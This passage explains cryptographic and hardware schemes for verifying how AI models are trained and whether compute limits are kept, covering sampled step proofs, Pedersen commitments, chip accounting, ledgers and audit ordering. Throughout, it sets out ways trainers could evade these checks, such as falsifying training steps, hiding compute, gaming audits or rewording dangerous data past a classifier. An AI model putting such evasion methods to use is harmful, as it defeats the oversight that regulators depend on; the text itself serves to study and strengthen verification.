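Sampling within a step works well against widespread changes. If the trainer falsified 1 percent of the entries in a multiplication, 4,605 samples would miss all of them with a probability of about 10^-20. Summed over 1,000 steps, 126 layers and 21 multiplications per layer, that probability is still only about 2 × 10^-14. But if the trainer falsified 0.1 percent of the entries, the same number of samples would miss all of them 1 percent of the time, and the verifier would need ten times as many samples to bring the probability back to 10^-20. Checking only some of the layers is even riskier. A trainer that falsified one layer out of 126 would escape a check of ten random layers 92 percent of the time.

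The sampling of steps dominates the paper's own example, in which the verifier checks 1,000 steps and the trainer has falsified 1 percent of them. The chance of missing every false step is 0.99^1000, or about 4.3 × 10^-5. For a run of 100,000 steps, the result depends heavily on how many steps are false:

| Falsified steps out of 100,000 | Chance that 1,000 sampled steps miss them all |
|---|---|
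| 1,000 | 0.0043 percent |
| 500 | 0.7 percent |
| 100 | 37 percent |
| 10 | 90 percent |
| 1 | 99 percent |

In general, the verifier catches a single bad step with a probability of only about 1,000/T, or 0.1 percent for a run of a million steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call their scheme "detection-grade". A single bad step can matter because one batch of several million tokens could hold all the samples needed to poison a language model. Liu and Sharma cite work by Souly and colleagues (2025), which found that the number of samples needed is nearly constant, however large the training set is.

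Cheats that add a lot of compute are easier to catch because they affect much of the run. If a trainer secretly doubled its training data, half of all steps would use examples from outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks of the input would expose it with 99 percent probability. Catching an extra 10 percent of data with the same probability would take 49 checks. Additional steps would show up in the tap's count of messages, and a wider or deeper model would not fit the declared shapes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checks aimed only at compute would cost $15,000 to $25,000. The running FLOP total in each step proof adds almost nothing to that cost.

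Thorough checks for other kinds of cheating cost much more. At $14,000 each, 1,000 full-step proofs would cost $14 million, or 14 percent of the $100 million that the paper assumes for the training run. The paper's proposed audit costs only about $326,000, but it includes just ten full-step proofs, along with 10,000 checks of single operations and 600 of intermediate size. If a trainer falsified one layer in 1 percent of the steps, the 10,000 small checks would miss it 45 percent of the time even if each covered a whole layer, and the larger checks would improve this only a little. The figure of 4.3 × 10^-5 therefore applies to the $14 million set of full-step proofs, not to the $326,000 audit.

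Faulty hardware can also make an honest run fail a check. Chips flip a bit without reporting an error about once in 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A replay would not reproduce the flipped bit, so the hashes would not match. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 of these errors in a run of this size. Spread over 100,000 steps, they could affect 0.1 to 1 percent of the steps, so a thorough check of 1,000 steps might find between one and ten faults in an honest run. A trainer could hide a few deliberate changes among these faults, and the paper lists a statistical test to distinguish the two as an open problem.

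### Estimates and unsolved problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that verification would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million budget. Most of this is the cost of making the run repeatable, which they measured using a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. They assume the same percentages hold for a model almost 60 times larger on thousands of GPUs.

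This may be optimistic. Large runs often split single matrix multiplications across the GPUs in a server, which then have to exchange results. The available ways of making this exchange repeatable lose 64 to 89 percent of the bandwidth of the links between the GPUs. The paper proposes a custom program to avoid the loss, but nobody has yet tested it in a full training run. The speed of the zkVM and the number of constraints per operation are also estimates.

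The forecast of 36 months to a deployable proof of concept depends on progress with thirteen open problems. Three concern the proofs, two repeatable execution, four the tap and other hardware, three the extension to other kinds of training, and one a tool that would translate ordinary training code into the private specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard three of the thirteen as critical:

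- making the gradient computation for attention repeatable at a cost of less than 5 percent (in isolation, this part currently slows down by 23 to 82 percent)
- translating between network traffic and tensors
- proving backpropagation, the computation of the gradients, in zero knowledge

According to the paper, backpropagation is the riskiest part, and nobody has yet proved it for a full language model in the number formats that GPUs use. The paper's first target is a model with one million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and it says that a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign of the protocol. The 36-month plan therefore seems to assume that the research succeeds.

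### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma have built a working system for a less hostile setting. It is meant to let researchers certify how they trained a model and publish the result on a shared leaderboard. A program on the trainer's machine writes a signed chain of records, one for each update. Each record contains fingerprints of the batch and of the model's state before and after the update.

The program hashes a sketch of the weights rather than all of them. To make the sketch, it multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix, which leaves a few weighted sums for each row. For example, if a row of weights is (5, 1, 4) and the sketch multiplies the entries by 1, 2 and 3 and adds the results, the sum is 19. Changing only one weight always changes the sum, so a cheater has to change at least two to keep it at 19, for example by changing the row to (7, 0, 4). In general,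 any change to a row that preserves all l of its sums must alter at least l + 1 weights.

After recording an update, the program decides pseudo-randomly whether to replay it. In the main tests it replayed 1 percent of updates. To replay an update, it restores the earlier state, repeats the update and compares the sketch, the full state of the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) and one randomly chosen weight. If a trainer uses undeclared data in k updates, the probability that the program replays none of them is 0.99^k. As in the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, this probability is 4.3 × 10^-5 for 1,000 bad updates and 99 percent for a single one.

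The tests covered models from 100 million to 2 billion weights. On two GPUs, training the largest model took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory. Detection rates for added, removed and exchanged data matched the theory closely. The 19 percent increase was measured on a model about 200 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, so it can't be compared directly with the estimate of 2 to 10 percent for the larger model.

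The mathematical guarantee is much weaker against a trainer that edits the weights directly and chooses changes that cancel out in the sketch. With a sketch of 20 sums per row and a model of 2 billion weights, such a change can affect as few as 21 weights. A replay compares one weight at random, so it has about a 1 in 100 million chance of finding a changed one, and only one update in a hundred is replayed. The evidence that the sketch can detect this attack is therefore mainly experimental. Liu and Sharma tried to alter the outputs of a 100-million-weight model while keeping its sketch constant, and the sketch still differed detectably in every attempt they plot. It is unclear whether this would hold for larger models and more determined attackers.

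The system also reveals more about the data, because its records contain fingerprints of short passages that let anyone test whether a given text was in the training set. This is useful on a leaderboard, where readers want to know whether a model was trained on the test questions. A company that treats its choice of data as a trade secret would probably refuse to use it.

The most important difference is that this scheme relies on trusting a recording program that runs on a computer whose scripts, memory and storage the trainer controls. The program holds the keys that sign the records. Liu and Sharma protect it by obfuscation, which scrambles the code so that reading it should not reveal the keys. They make the strong assumption that the trainer cannot extract or change the code or imitate its behaviour. They cite a 2002 design by Chow and colleagues for hiding an encryption key inside a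 program, but Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi published a way to extract the key from that design in 2004.

A zkVM could replace the obfuscated program and remove the assumption, but Liu and Sharma chose obfuscation for speed. A trainer that obtained the signing keys could produce a complete, correctly signed record of a run that never took place, and there would be no network tap data to check it against.

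## Committing to compute totals

To enforce a compute limit, a verifier needs the trainer's compute total and some assurance that it covers everything. The step proofs of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues can carry a running total. In a simpler arrangement, the trainer publishes a Pedersen commitment to its compute every month, and the verifier adds up the commitments without opening them. The arithmetic is easy in both cases, but linking the total to real chips is much harder.

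### A running total inside the step proofs

In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, every step proof includes a public counter F, which must stay within the limit that the trainer declared before the run:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ limit

Here f(t) is the number of operations that the private specification implies for step t. Suppose f(t) is 3 × 10^20 at every step and the limit is 3.0 × 10^25. After 50,000 steps the counter is 1.5 × 10^25. The trainer can still prove step 100,000, but no valid proof exists for step 100,001.

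The counter is public, so anyone can calculate the number of operations per step from two readings and, if they know the batch size, estimate the model's size. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this because the regulations they have in mind already require trainers to disclose a model's approximate scale.

The counter adds up declared work without measuring the work actually done. Carrying the sum through the whole run would also require a proof of every step, but the protocol proves only a sample. For a dense model this gap matters little, because the total can also be calculated from the specification and the number of entries in the hash chain. A trainer that wants to exceed its limit therefore has to run something other than what it declared.

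The trainer could train a wider model than it declared. The Merkle tree of the starting weights has one leaf per weight, ordered according to the declared dimensions. If the trainer declares a matrix with 16,384 columns but uses one with 20,000, the first weight of the second row is leaf 20,001 instead of leaf 16,385. Opening that one weight would expose the difference, because its path would lead to the wrong leaf. Extra layers would be detected because the output of the last declared layer would go into further layers instead of producing the model's answer, and the gradients would not match. The trainer could commit to a decoy of the declared size, but the network tap would expose it.

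It could also use more data. Suppose the trainer has committed to one trillion tokens and trains on ten trillion. Only one step in ten then uses committed data. For each challenge, the verifier picks a random step and asks for a proof that its examples come from the committed dataset, and the trainer can answer with a probability of 1/10. It can answer two independent challenges with a probability of 1/100, so two challenges catch it 99 percent of the time. In general, if the real dataset is α times as large as the committed one, Q challenges succeed with probability

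P = 1 − α^(−Q).

The verifier needs more challenges to detect a smaller excess. For 1 percent of extra data, it needs 463 challenges to have a 99 percent chance of detection. At the paper's estimate of no more than $12 for its smallest kind of challenge, these would cost at most about $5,600.

The formula assumes that the extra data appears in steps on the ledger. But if the specification fixes the batch size and the number of steps, undeclared examples in those steps only replace declared ones and add no compute. To exceed the limit, the trainer has to either enlarge the batches, which changes the shapes of the committed tensors, or run extra steps and leave them off the ledger.

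Counting the rounds of communication recorded by the tap reveals undeclared steps. If the chain has 100,000 entries and the tap has recorded 110,000 rounds, the trainer has run 10,000 undeclared steps. This works only if the servers exchange data at every step. A single server with eight H100 chips could train unobserved, but it would need about a century to reach 10^25 FLOP. Methods that let servers train separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging data are a more serious problem, because the trainer could run undeclared steps between exchanges.

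### Adding commitments without opening them

Pedersen commitments need much less machinery. Multiplying two of them adds both their contents and their random numbers:

g^m1 h^r1 × g^m2 h^r2 = g^(m1 + m2) h^(r1 + r2)

In the toy group (p = 23, q = 11, g = 2, h = 13), suppose a trainer used 5 units of compute in January and 4 in February. With r = 3 the January commitment is 16, and with r = 6 the February commitment is 4. Anyone can multiply them to get 64, which is 18 modulo 23. The trainer then reveals only the sums, m = 9 and r = 9. Working modulo 23, the verifier computes 2^9 = 6 and 13^9 = 3 and confirms that their product is 18. The verifier now knows the total for the two months but not how it was split between them.

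Sun and colleagues use this property to add committed tensors in proofs of training. *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (2010) applies it to electricity, so a supplier can check a household's bill without learning when the household used power. A literature search found no published scheme that sums Pedersen commitments to amounts of AI compute. The scheme described here therefore combines known parts, and nobody appears to have tested it for this purpose.

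### Why the entries need range proofs

In March the trainer uses 8 units and commits to them with r = 1. The commitment is again 16; repeats are likely because the group has only eleven elements. The product of all three commitments is 18 × 16 = 288, or 12 modulo 23. The true total is 17, but exponents in this group count modulo 11, so 17 is equivalent to 6 and the trainer can open the 12 as m = 6 and r = 10. Adding 8 has the same effect as subtracting 3, so a trainer with a limit of 10 appears to have stayed well below it.

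Honest totals would never wrap around, because q has 77 digits on the usual curves and a compute total has about 26. But a trainer can make the sum wrap on purpose. It could commit truthfully to 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP in each of January and February, and then commit to q − 1.5 × 10^25 in March. The total would open as 2.5 × 10^25, below a limit of 3.0 × 10^25, although the trainer had used at least 4.0 × 10^25. This would not break the binding property, and the verifier could not detect the false March entry because the commitment hides it perfectly.

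A range proof prevents this by showing that a committed number lies between 0 and 2^n − 1. The simplest version uses the binary digits. For January's 5, which is 101 in binary, the trainer commits to the digits 1, 0 and 1 separately, with random numbers 1, 2 and 6. The commitments are 3, 8 and 12. The verifier weights them by the place values 4, 2 and 1 and checks that they produce the original commitment:

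3^4 × 8^2 × 12 = 16 mod 23

The trainer also gives a short proof that each of the three commitments contains either 0 or 1. Three binary digits cannot represent more than 7, so the trainer cannot produce such a proof for March's value of 8.

With 64 digits, this method would need 64 commitments and 64 proofs. Bulletproofs, a widely used type of range proof, put all the digits into one commitment with many generators. The trainer then uses random challenges to fold the list of digits in half repeatedly until one value is left, which takes six rounds for 64 digits. Each round adds two elements to the proof, and the rest of the proof has nine, for a total of 21 elements, or 672 bytes. According to *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), the original work on Bulletproofs reported a verification time of 3.9 milliseconds. Bulletproofs need no trusted setup because they use the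 same kind of publicly derived generators as the commitments.

A 64-bit number only goes up to about 1.8 × 10^19, so the ledger would have to count in larger units. In units of 10^15 FLOP, a limit of 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP is 30 billion. Twelve monthly entries below 2^64 add up to less than 2^68, which is far too small to wrap around. In the toy group, which lacks this margin, two entries of 7 would each pass a three-bit range proof, but their sum, 14, would open as 3. *An Accurate, Scalable and Verifiable Protocol for Federated Differentially Private Averaging* (2020) also uses range proofs to keep the modulus from affecting a sum of hidden values.

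The trainer can also keep the total secret. The verifier divides g^limit by the product of the commitments, which gives a commitment to the unused part of the limit. With a limit of 10 and only the January and February entries, the verifier computes 2^10 / 18 = 16 mod 23, a commitment to 1. A range proof for the unused part shows that the total does not exceed the limit. If the total did exceed it, the unused part would be negative and would appear as a number close to q, which is far outside the range when q has a realistic size. A year of entries needs thirteen range proofs, one for each month and one for the unused part. Separate proofs take up about 8.7 kilobytes in total, and a combined proof takes up less than one kilobyte.

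These proofs show only that the trainer added its entries correctly. A trainer that committed to zero every month could still produce valid range proofs. In the electricity scheme, a meter supplies the readings, so the household can't make them up, but AI compute has no equivalent device yet.

### Metering the chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. The paper classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but lacks working prototypes. The cheapest option would use the performance counters that H100 chips already have. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined cheater, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging. Another proposal would spread 10,000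 small security blocks over the chip, each with its own usage allowance. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors, but no single enclosure would protect them.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a separate guarantee processor that monitors an AI chip's work inside a tamper-evident enclosure. Both sides could inspect the open-source design for backdoors. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for claims about past compute, but to guarantee that a chip will stay below a limit in future, the enclosure would also have to disable the chip when someone breaks in.

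Petrie and Aarne want such devices in large data centres by 2027. But they estimate that if manufacturers built the devices into new chips, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of development until chips without them no longer mattered for frontier training. They therefore also consider additions to existing hardware, such as a modified network card. A cap inside each chip would still not be enough, because a trainer could split a large job into parts that each stay below the cap, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out.

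### Counting the same compute once

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a scheme in which guarantee processors would add up compute across chips using receipts. Each processor would attach to every intermediate result a receipt, a verifiable record of the operations that went into it. The next processor would add its own operations to the record and pass the result on. The receipts for a finished model would lead back to the random starting weights.

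Adding the receipts together can count the same operations twice. Suppose one chip performs 100 operations to produce a result and sends it to two others, which perform 10 and 20 more operations on it. Their receipts show 110 and 120, so a fourth chip that combines their results and adds their receipts would get a total of 230. The correct total is 130, because both receipts include the first chip's 100 operations. A receipt must therefore identify where its operations took place as well as how many there were.

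A compute total can also be too low. Petrie and Aarne discuss "laundering" compute through outside data. For example, a trainer could save a half-trained model outside the monitored system and reload it as if it were ordinary data with no history. The guarantee processors would then count only the second half of its training.

Whether to count shared compute more than once depends on what the verifier is checking. Suppose a base model takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a trainer uses another 1.5 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^24 to develop it into two products. Under a limit on each model's cumulative compute, the base counts towards both products. Their totals are 9.5 × 10^24 and 10.5 × 10^24, and the second exceeds a limit of 10^25. But the chips performed only 12 × 10^24 operations in total. A verifier comparing the ledger with a data centre's capacity has to use this figure, not the 20 × 10^24 obtained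 by adding the models' totals.

### Comparing the total with installed capacity

Without trustworthy meters, a verifier can still count chips and work out how much computation they could have done. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. Once the verifier has checked part of the data centre's log of chip activity, the operator has to show that the chip-hours still unexplained are too few for a violation.

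A cluster of 16,384 H100 chips provides 35.4 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, a declared run of 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP uses about 21.1 million chip-hours, which leaves 14.3 million. A second run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 7.0 million, so the trainer has to account for at least another 7.3 million before the verifier can rule out such a run. The verifier should also assume that a cheater would be more efficient than the declared run. An H100 can work up to twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a hidden run might fit into 3.5 million chip-hours.

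Pedersen commitments would suit this comparison if the number of chips is public. The trainer would commit separately to the chip-hours used for training, used for running finished models, and left idle, with a range proof for each. The product of the three commitments would have to be a commitment to 35.4 million. The trainer would then have to record a secret run under a false category, where a spot check might find it.

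A trainer could try to enter one honest job twice, so that the duplicate accounts for the hours of a secret run. To prevent this, the ledger could use a Merkle tree with exactly one leaf for each chip and hour. Fourteen bits identify the chip and twelve identify the hour, so every chip-hour has one fixed place in the tree and a path of 26 hashes. The trainer would have to put either a job or "idle" in each leaf, and could not assign the same chip-hour to two jobs.

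### A precedent from nuclear arms control

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a design for nuclear declarations that arranges its Merkle tree in the same way. The design was meant to resolve a deadlock between the United States and North Korea. The United States demanded a complete list of nuclear sites at the start of negotiations, but North Korea had reason to refuse because the list could serve as a target map if talks failed.

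Their proposal lays a grid of 151,200 points over North Korea, one at every minute of latitude and longitude. Each point corresponds to one leaf of a Merkle tree, reached by an 18-digit binary key. The leaf contains a commitment either to the details of a site or to the statement that there is no site. Only about 100 to 200 leaves would describe real sites, but outsiders could not tell which. North Korea would hand over the root, which might be only 256 bits long, and could not then change the list.

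As negotiations progressed, North Korea would open one leaf at a time. An opened leaf might at first reveal only the type of site, its position, its status and a hash of further details. The numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium could stay hidden until just before an inspection. Each leaf would also include a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea prepared the commitment after receiving the number.

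The grid also helps with sites missing from the list. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open that leaf. If the leaf described a site, the inspectors could wait for the scheduled visit. If it was empty, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk would give North Korea a reason to declare every site at the start.

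*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) dealt with confirming upper limits on warhead numbers, which is closer to a compute cap. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combined commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to track individual warheads. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state could show that it keeps to a missile limit even without a treaty partner. The state would commit to its declarations, then open silos selected using public random numbers so that satellites could confirm they are empty.

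A state could declare data centres on a similar grid, but inspections would reveal less than they do for warheads. A warhead remains evidence for as long as it exists, whereas inspectors who reach a data centre a month after a secret training run may find only idle chips with nothing left in memory.

### Chips and runs outside the record

No commitment can show that the trainer declared all its chips or all its runs. An undeclared run can also be fairly small. At 40 percent of peak speed, 3,250 H100 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Including servers and cooling, they would draw about 4.5 megawatts, a small fraction of what the largest AI data centres use, and newer chips would need less power.

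Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list five ways in which a state could look for such facilities without the other side's permission, and a way around each:

| Method | What it could detect | How a cheater might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Cooling equipment and waste heat | Build underground or release the heat into a large body of water |
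| Energy monitoring | The power use of a large cluster | Place the data centre in a power plant |
| Customs data | Unexplained imports of chips | Make chips locally or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Insiders' knowledge of a secret site | Keep the staff small and isolated |

These methods are more useful together because anyone hiding a facility has to evade all of them. Their error rates are largely unknown. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training.

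Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to work better than searching for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a registry could record each chip when it leaves the factory, and inspectors or cameras could then check that it stays where its owner says it is. For chips already in use, the registry would have to start from owners' reports and physical inspections. If that first count missed 3,250 H100s, their owner could use them to train a model above the European threshold while the ledger still balanced every month.

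## Keeping the ledger in order and the same for everyone

A binding commitment stops the trainer from opening its March entry to different data, but the ledger's operator could still replace that entry with a new one that has the same date. The ledger must therefore ensure that nobody can remove, change or back-date an entry, that everyone sees the same entries, and that the trainer finishes its record before it learns what the verifier will check.

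### Order and dates

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues link the steps of a run in a chain of hashes, which they call anchors:

anchor(t) = H(label ‖ anchor(t − 1) ‖ C(t) ‖ h(t) ‖ t)

Here C(t) commits to the tensors and the optimiser's state at step t, and h(t) is the network tap's fingerprint of the traffic. The label marks the hash as a link in this chain, so nobody can pass it off as something else. If the trainer later changed step 40,000 of a 100,000-step run, the anchor for that step and the 60,000 after it would change, and anyone who had saved only the final anchor would notice.

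A reader has to recompute every link between two anchors to confirm that the later one continues from the earlier one. Logs with many readers use a Merkle tree instead. In the earlier tree with four items, the root was R = H(N01 ‖ N23). When two more items arrive, the operator hashes them into N45 and publishes the new root R′ = H(R ‖ N45). A regulator who saved R asks for N45, computes H(R ‖ N45) and compares the result with R′. If the operator had altered one of the first four items, R′ would have been computed from a different root and the comparison would fail. For a log of a million entries, such a consistency proof takes at most 21 hashes.

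The date on an entry may be false, but outsiders can work out the earliest and latest that the entry could have been made. An entry that contains an unpredictable public number cannot be older than that number, which is why the nuclear escrow of Philippe and colleagues includes a random number from the inspectors. An entry also cannot be newer than the first root covering it that someone outside the operator's control has saved. In the 1990s the company Surety began printing root hashes in the classified pages of the New York Times, since nobody can alter every library's copy of a newspaper.

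### Why the trainer must not know the sample

Suppose the verifier will check 1,000 of 100,000 training steps and the trainer knows in advance which ones. The trainer can use forbidden data in the other 99,000 steps and carry out the checked ones as declared. All 1,000 proofs will pass, because each takes the weights before its step as given and shows only that the step followed the specification. If the trainer cheated on 99,000 steps without knowing which would be checked, its chance of escaping detection would be about 0.01^1000.

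The verifier commits to a secret seed before training and reveals it only after the record is frozen. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, the verifier freezes the record by signing the last anchor, together with the number of steps and the pre-training commitment. A record changed after that would no longer match the signed value. If the verifier revealed the seed before signing, the trainer could rewrite the unsigned part of the record to suit the sample.

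Part of the seed for the sample has to come from outside the trainer's control. Computing the sample from the trainer's own last anchor would make the verifier's secret unnecessary, but the trainer could then vary some unimportant value in the last step until the sample missed its false steps. With 100 false steps, a sample of 1,000 misses them all 37 percent of the time, so the trainer would need about three attempts on average. With 1,000 false steps it would need about 23,000, but each attempt would only require computing hashes.

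A verifier's seed can leak, for instance through a bribed employee. To reduce this risk, several verifiers can each commit to a seed and hash all the seeds together, because the result stays unpredictable as long as one seed remains secret. However, the last verifier to open its seed can work out the sample first and refuse to open if it dislikes the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count a missing seed as non-compliance. An agreement would have to hold this against the verifier, which could otherwise make an honest run fail by withholding its seed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also allow a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at fixed times, to replace the seed. The parties must then choose the beacon before training starts, and the freeze must be public before the beacon publishes its number. Otherwise a trainer could prepare several records, wait for the number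 and claim to have frozen the record that passes.

### When the trainer cannot answer

The verifier must count every missing value as a failed check, without exception. Suppose half of all steps are false and the verifier checks ten. The trainer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing. But if the verifier draws a replacement for every file the trainer reports lost, the trainer can report every false step as lost and will have ten honest answers after about twenty draws. Even limited leniency weakens the check. If 10 percent of steps are false and the verifier checks 20, the trainer passes 12 percent of the time. If the verifier overlooks up to two missing answers, this rises to 68 percent.

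The rule is hard on an honest trainer whose disk fails, and impossible to meet if the verifier asks about weights deleted weeks ago. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore describe a variant that divides the run into windows. The verifier commits to a separate seed before each window starts, freezes the window when it ends and then reveals the seed. The trainer must deliver its proofs by a deadline and may delete its files only after the verifier has accepted them. With windows of 1,000 steps and ten samples in each, a run of 100,000 steps would still have 1,000 samples. The paper's error bound for a single freeze does not automatically apply to this variant, which would need its own analysis of timing on the ledger.

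### Audit data that arrive too early

The order matters just as much when the verifier tests a finished model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines schemes for proving that a hidden model is accurate, fair or protective of private data. It shows that a company that sees the audit data before committing to its model can, without breaking the cryptography, build a model that behaves well on those data alone.

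Their main example is an insurer that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. The insurer takes every audit case with its correct answer and surrounds it with invented cases that differ slightly in one feature, all labelled "deny". With 20 features, this makes 40 invented cases for each real one. The insurer then trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, on all of these cases. The tree answers every audit case correctly and denies nearly everything else. A proof of correct training would not expose the fraud, because the insurer did train the tree correctly on the data it committed to.

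In one attack, a model scored over 99 percent on the audit data and under 30 percent on fresh data from the same source. A similar attack on fairness audits almost eliminated the measured gap between men and women during the audit, but the gap was close to its maximum in use. Standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data were not a reliable defense, because the attacker could add copies of the audit cases until the averages matched. The effect was weaker for neural networks, which are harder to steer this way. On US employment data, a network scored 88.8 percent on the audit cases and 69.8 percent on others.

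Six of the nine published schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. Three of these six give too little detail for a firm verdict but suggest using public datasets, which a company would know in advance.

The proposed remedy is for the company to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh data, and to run the proof after that. If the auditor draws n cases at random, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by δ or more is at most 2e^(−2nδ²). For 10,000 cases and a δ of two percentage points, this is about 0.07 percent. An auditor who wants at most 5 percent errors would accept a measured rate of up to 7 percent and could then be confident that the true rate is no higher than 9 percent.

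The ledger must record the model's root before the audit data. The auditor needs new data for every audit because the company has already seen the old cases. Even with the right order, a company can prove that it used a training method that protects individuals' data, yet weaken that protection by entering one person's record many times. Luck and colleagues leave this problem open.

The declaration of 1 March in the earlier example has a related weakness. It relies on a public classifier to show that the dataset contains little dangerous biology, so a trainer could reword dangerous texts until the classifier no longer flags them, then commit to the dataset. To guard against this, the verifier could commit to a second, secret classifier beforehand and reveal it once the dataset's root is on the ledger.

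### Split views and witnesses

Suppose a trainer has to explain the 14.3 million spare chip-hours from the earlier example. With the operator's help, it shows regulators in Brussels a ledger that assigns those hours to American customers, and shows regulators in Washington a ledger that assigns them to European customers. Neither regulator can easily question the customers named in its copy, because they are outside its territory. Both copies pass every consistency check because entries have only been added to each, never changed or removed.

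Web browsers face a similar problem with certificates, the signed files that tell them which key belongs to which website. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, and major browsers now expect a certificate to come with signed receipts from public logs. Each log's operator regularly signs the log's current root together with the number of entries. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator has cheated, but someone has to see both to detect it.

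Independent witnesses make this more likely. A witness remembers the last root it signed and asks for a consistency proof before it signs the next one. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. An honest witness signs only one version of the history, so an operator that wants to maintain two versions needs some witnesses to sign both. If there are n witnesses and a root needs k signatures, at least 2k − n of them have to cheat. But n − k + 1 witnesses can stop the log by refusing to sign:

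| Signatures required out of ten | Cheating witnesses needed for a split view | Refusals that stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

With only five signatures required, the operator can show one history to half of the witnesses and another to the rest without corrupting anyone.

### A treaty log or a public blockchain

The parties to a treaty could act as witnesses themselves. If every root needs the signatures of all parties, a state that guards its own signing key knows that no second history can exist, without having to trust anyone else's signature. But this gives every state a veto. A government that expects an awkward challenge could stop signing and halt the log for everyone. The treaty would have to treat this as a breach or accept roots with, say, four signatures out of five, in which case a split view would require at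 least three states to sign both versions.

A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend under common rules. No treaty party can halt it, and it would keep running even if the parties stopped cooperating. But people outside the treaty decide its rules. After a large theft in 2016, most users of the Ethereum blockchain switched to a version that returned the money, while a minority continued with the original as Ethereum Classic. An agreement would have to specify which branch counts after such a split. Everyone can also read a public blockchain, so competitors could see when a trainer publishes entries and how many. Size is also a problem, because the Merkle roots alone for 100,000 steps of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would take up about 2.4 gigabytes.

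Combining the two seems better than using either alone. The parties would keep the log among themselves and publish its latest root on a blockchain once a day. The public would see 32 bytes a day, and a state that stopped signing could not remove or change the roots already published.

### How much OVIG assumes

*OVIG* applies the same order of events on a public blockchain. It is meant for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. After training, the company posts one Merkle root for the saved states and one for the finished model. Only then does the protocol compute the audit seed:

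seed = H("audit" ‖ model root ‖ state root ‖ ρ)

The value ρ comes from a later block or a public beacon. Because it did not exist when the company posted the roots, the company could not try out variants in advance.

In the paper's cost example, a million training steps form 500 intervals, and the seed selects 25 of them. Five committee members each repeat the selected intervals and compare the resulting gradients with the company's. They accept small differences, within limits set beforehand from honest runs on different GPUs. The audit adds 14.3 percent to the computing cost. In tests on models with up to 4 billion weights, the check detected every shortcut in the intervals it opened, and an attacker who stayed within the limits could not change any of the targeted predictions. These results apply only to opened intervals, and a single false interval has a 95 percent chance of not being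 among the 25.

The protocol assumes that nobody can predict or influence the selection, but whoever produces the block that supplies ρ may be able to discard it and try again. If 30 of the 500 intervals are false, the sample has about a 20 percent chance of missing them all, and one extra attempt raises that chance to 37 percent. The paper's blockchain costs come from a test network of Base, which launched with Coinbase as its only block producer. A randomness beacon run jointly by several organisations would be safer.

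It also assumes that the company wants to maximise profit. The company pays a deposit and loses some of it if an interval fails. If a cheat is confined to one interval and has a 5 percent chance of detection, then with the paper's 0.5 percent allowance for false alarms, each extra dollar of secret gain requires about $21 more in penalties. This works for a fine-tuning job that needs a deposit of about $500, but a state that values a forbidden model at $1 billion would have to risk about $21 billion.

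*OVIG* also lists the availability of the saved states as an assumption, although its check cannot accept an interval if the company fails to produce that interval's states. It gives the data to the committee, which a frontier trainer would be very unlikely to allow.

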